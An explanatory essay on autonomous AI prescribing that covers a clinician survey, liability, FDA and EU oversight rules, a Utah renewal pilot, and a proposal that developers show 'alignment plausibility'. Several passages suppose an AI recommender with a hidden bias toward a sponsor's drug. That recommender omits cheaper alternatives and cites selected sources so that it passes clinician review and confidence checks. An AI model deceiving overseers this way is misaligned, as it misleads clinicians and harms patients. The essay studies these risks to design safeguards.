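*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 136 American clinicians who can prescribe, most of them from one university hospital system. The survey asked about AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. For patients without complex conditions, 23.5% supported this for refills of low-risk drugs. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. Most respondents were familiar with AI, since 86% used it in their work.

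About two-thirds of respondents said they would permit autonomous prescribing only if the AI stopped and referred a case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. The help respondents wanted also depended on why the AI's confidence was low. When medical evidence supported several treatments, 71% wanted to see the competing options. When the AI had data on too few similar patients, only 37% did, and 47% wanted it to show the clinical data without a recommendation.

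A confidence threshold protects patients from recommendations made with low confidence, but not from those that put someone else's interests first. An AI could correctly predict, with 95% confidence, that a sponsor's expensive drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and never mention that a cheap one would do the same. Because its confidence is high, it would not refer the case. One respondent feared that drug or AI companies could bias the recommendations.

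The survey also described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had prescribed, and respondents rated each party's responsibility from 0 to 5. On average, they held the developer, regulator and health system more responsible than the clinician and patient. The gap was narrowest when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had reviewed the case and agreed. Respondents held the patient least responsible in every version of the case, although the patient had consented to the use of AI. These ratings are opinions about fairness from people with a stake in the answer, and courts may decide differently.

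In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn that clinicians could be held legally liable for errors they have little control over. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 13 papers arguing that responsibility should stay with clinicians, while two pointed out that developers and vendors increasingly influence the decisions.

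Placing all the liability on the clinician gives the companies that could find and remove a bias less reason to do so, while placing none on the clinician makes approving everything unread the easy choice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes avoiding both problems by dividing responsibility. Developers would be responsible for the system's documented limits and its updates, hospitals for local testing and monitoring, and clinicians for interpreting the output in light of the patient's condition. The developer would then be responsible for a hidden bias toward a sponsor's drug, and the hospital for failing to notice that prescriptions of the drug had doubled.

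### What the rules require

In the United States, software that recommends treatments to clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it lets them review the basis of each recommendation for themselves, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA issued new guidance on which software qualifies in January 2026. Software that does not qualify is still legal, but its maker must meet the FDA's requirements for devices. According to LaRocco and colleagues, autonomous agents are regulated as devices, and the FDA has not cleared any AI service to prescribe autonomously.

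A recommender with the wrong aim could pass the review test by showing the clinician accurate sources while leaving out equally good evidence for another treatment, like the LLM that cites only a sponsor's preferred guidelines. A rule that also required the best evidence for the main alternative would make such an omission harder to hide.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. A hospital can give a clinician the power to override a recommendation without knowing the system's aims. But the clinician can only partly understand the system's limits, and a consistent preference for one company's drug would not look like a malfunction. This oversight duty is not yet in force for high-risk systems.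 A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, such as many medical devices.

Utah is piloting an AI agent from the company Doctronic that processes prescription renewals for chronic conditions without a clinician approving each decision. The pilot covers 192 drugs. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would go further and let AI qualify as a prescriber. There is little evidence for either step. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing, in which an algorithm prescribed a drug to prevent a complication of transplants and physicians could veto its prescriptions.

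Restricting the agent to renewals protects patients even if nobody can check its aims. A clinician has already chosen the drug, so the agent cannot start a patient on a sponsor's product. It could still renew a drug the patient no longer needs, and a company that earned a fee for each renewal would benefit. The state could look for this by having clinicians decide a random sample of the same requests without seeing the agent's decisions. If they refused 10% and the agent refused 2%, somebody should find out why. Some of LaRocco's respondents raised another risk, that doctors who no longer see refill requests will lose track of patients due for a visit.

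### What patients should be told

Patients expect a clinician to protect them from an AI's mistakes. Focus group participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted their clinicians to keep the final say over treatment. In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary. If a doctor approves an AI's plan after a few seconds and doesn't tell the patient how brief the review was, the patient will believe the doctor has checked the plan properly when the doctor has barely looked at it.

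Telling patients about the use of AI matters more when it could have changed their treatment. Disclosing every use of software would bury these cases among spelling corrections and appointment reminders. For example, a cardiologist could tell a patient that software recommended ablation, say whether she agrees and why, describe the alternative, and say whether any trial has shown that patients do better with the software. The patient also has reason to want to know if the hospital or the software supplier earns more from one of the options.

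Disclosure only partly justifies acting on an unverifiable recommendation. A patient can accept a 0.8% risk of tamponade from ablation because trials have measured it. Nobody can give her a comparable figure for the chance that the software favours the hospital's revenue, and she is less able than her doctor to investigate. Her consent makes the decision more her own, but it does not relieve the hospital of its duty to check. The clinicians in the survey seem to have taken a similar view when they held the consenting patient least responsible for the harm.

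### Should developers have to show "alignment plausibility"?

*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, July 2026) proposes asking developers directly for evidence about a medical AI system's aims. The proposal is modelled on biological plausibility, the familiar requirement that the maker of a health product explain why it should work. For instance, the maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor explains how the light signal the monitor reads follows blood flow. Similarly, the developer of a medical AI would show that the system's values, training and oversight are together consistent with good outcomes for patients.

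The argument would have three parts, modelled on the ethical codes, training and supervision that lead society to trust human therapists. The developer would state the system's values in enough detail to guide clinical decisions, show that training instilled them, and show that monitoring can detect drift and slow-developing harm. The claim would apply to the complete product, including any instructions and safeguards added to the underlying model, when used for a particular purpose.

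For an ablation recommender, the stated values might include giving no weight to the hospital's income. The developer would have to show that nothing in the training rewarded recommending more procedures, and the hospital would monitor whether well-insured patients had more ablations than others with the same symptoms. Each statement would give a regulator or critic something specific to challenge. A company that secretly took a sponsor's money could still list admirable values, but it would have to lie to a regulator to do so.

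Williams and colleagues wrote mainly about mental health chatbots, whose harms can build up over months without any single dangerous message. They acknowledge that the science needed to test such claims is immature. Developers often use one AI model to judge whether another follows the stated values, so a flaw that both models share could go unnoticed. The researchers see the immature science as a reason to adopt the standard now, because the demand for evidence would push developers to create better methods.

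Regulators can reasonably consider an argument about a system's aims if they treat it as an addition to outcome trials. Biological plausibility has never been enough alone, as the history of breast surgery and beta-carotene shows, and a plausible account of a system's aims could be just as wrong. Trials are weakest after an update, in groups too small to study separately, and for outcomes that nobody measured, so such an account would be most useful there. In those cases a regulator has to decide whether to trust the system beyond the evidence, and a detailed, checkable account of what the developer trained it to do is a better basis for that decision than the developer's reputation.
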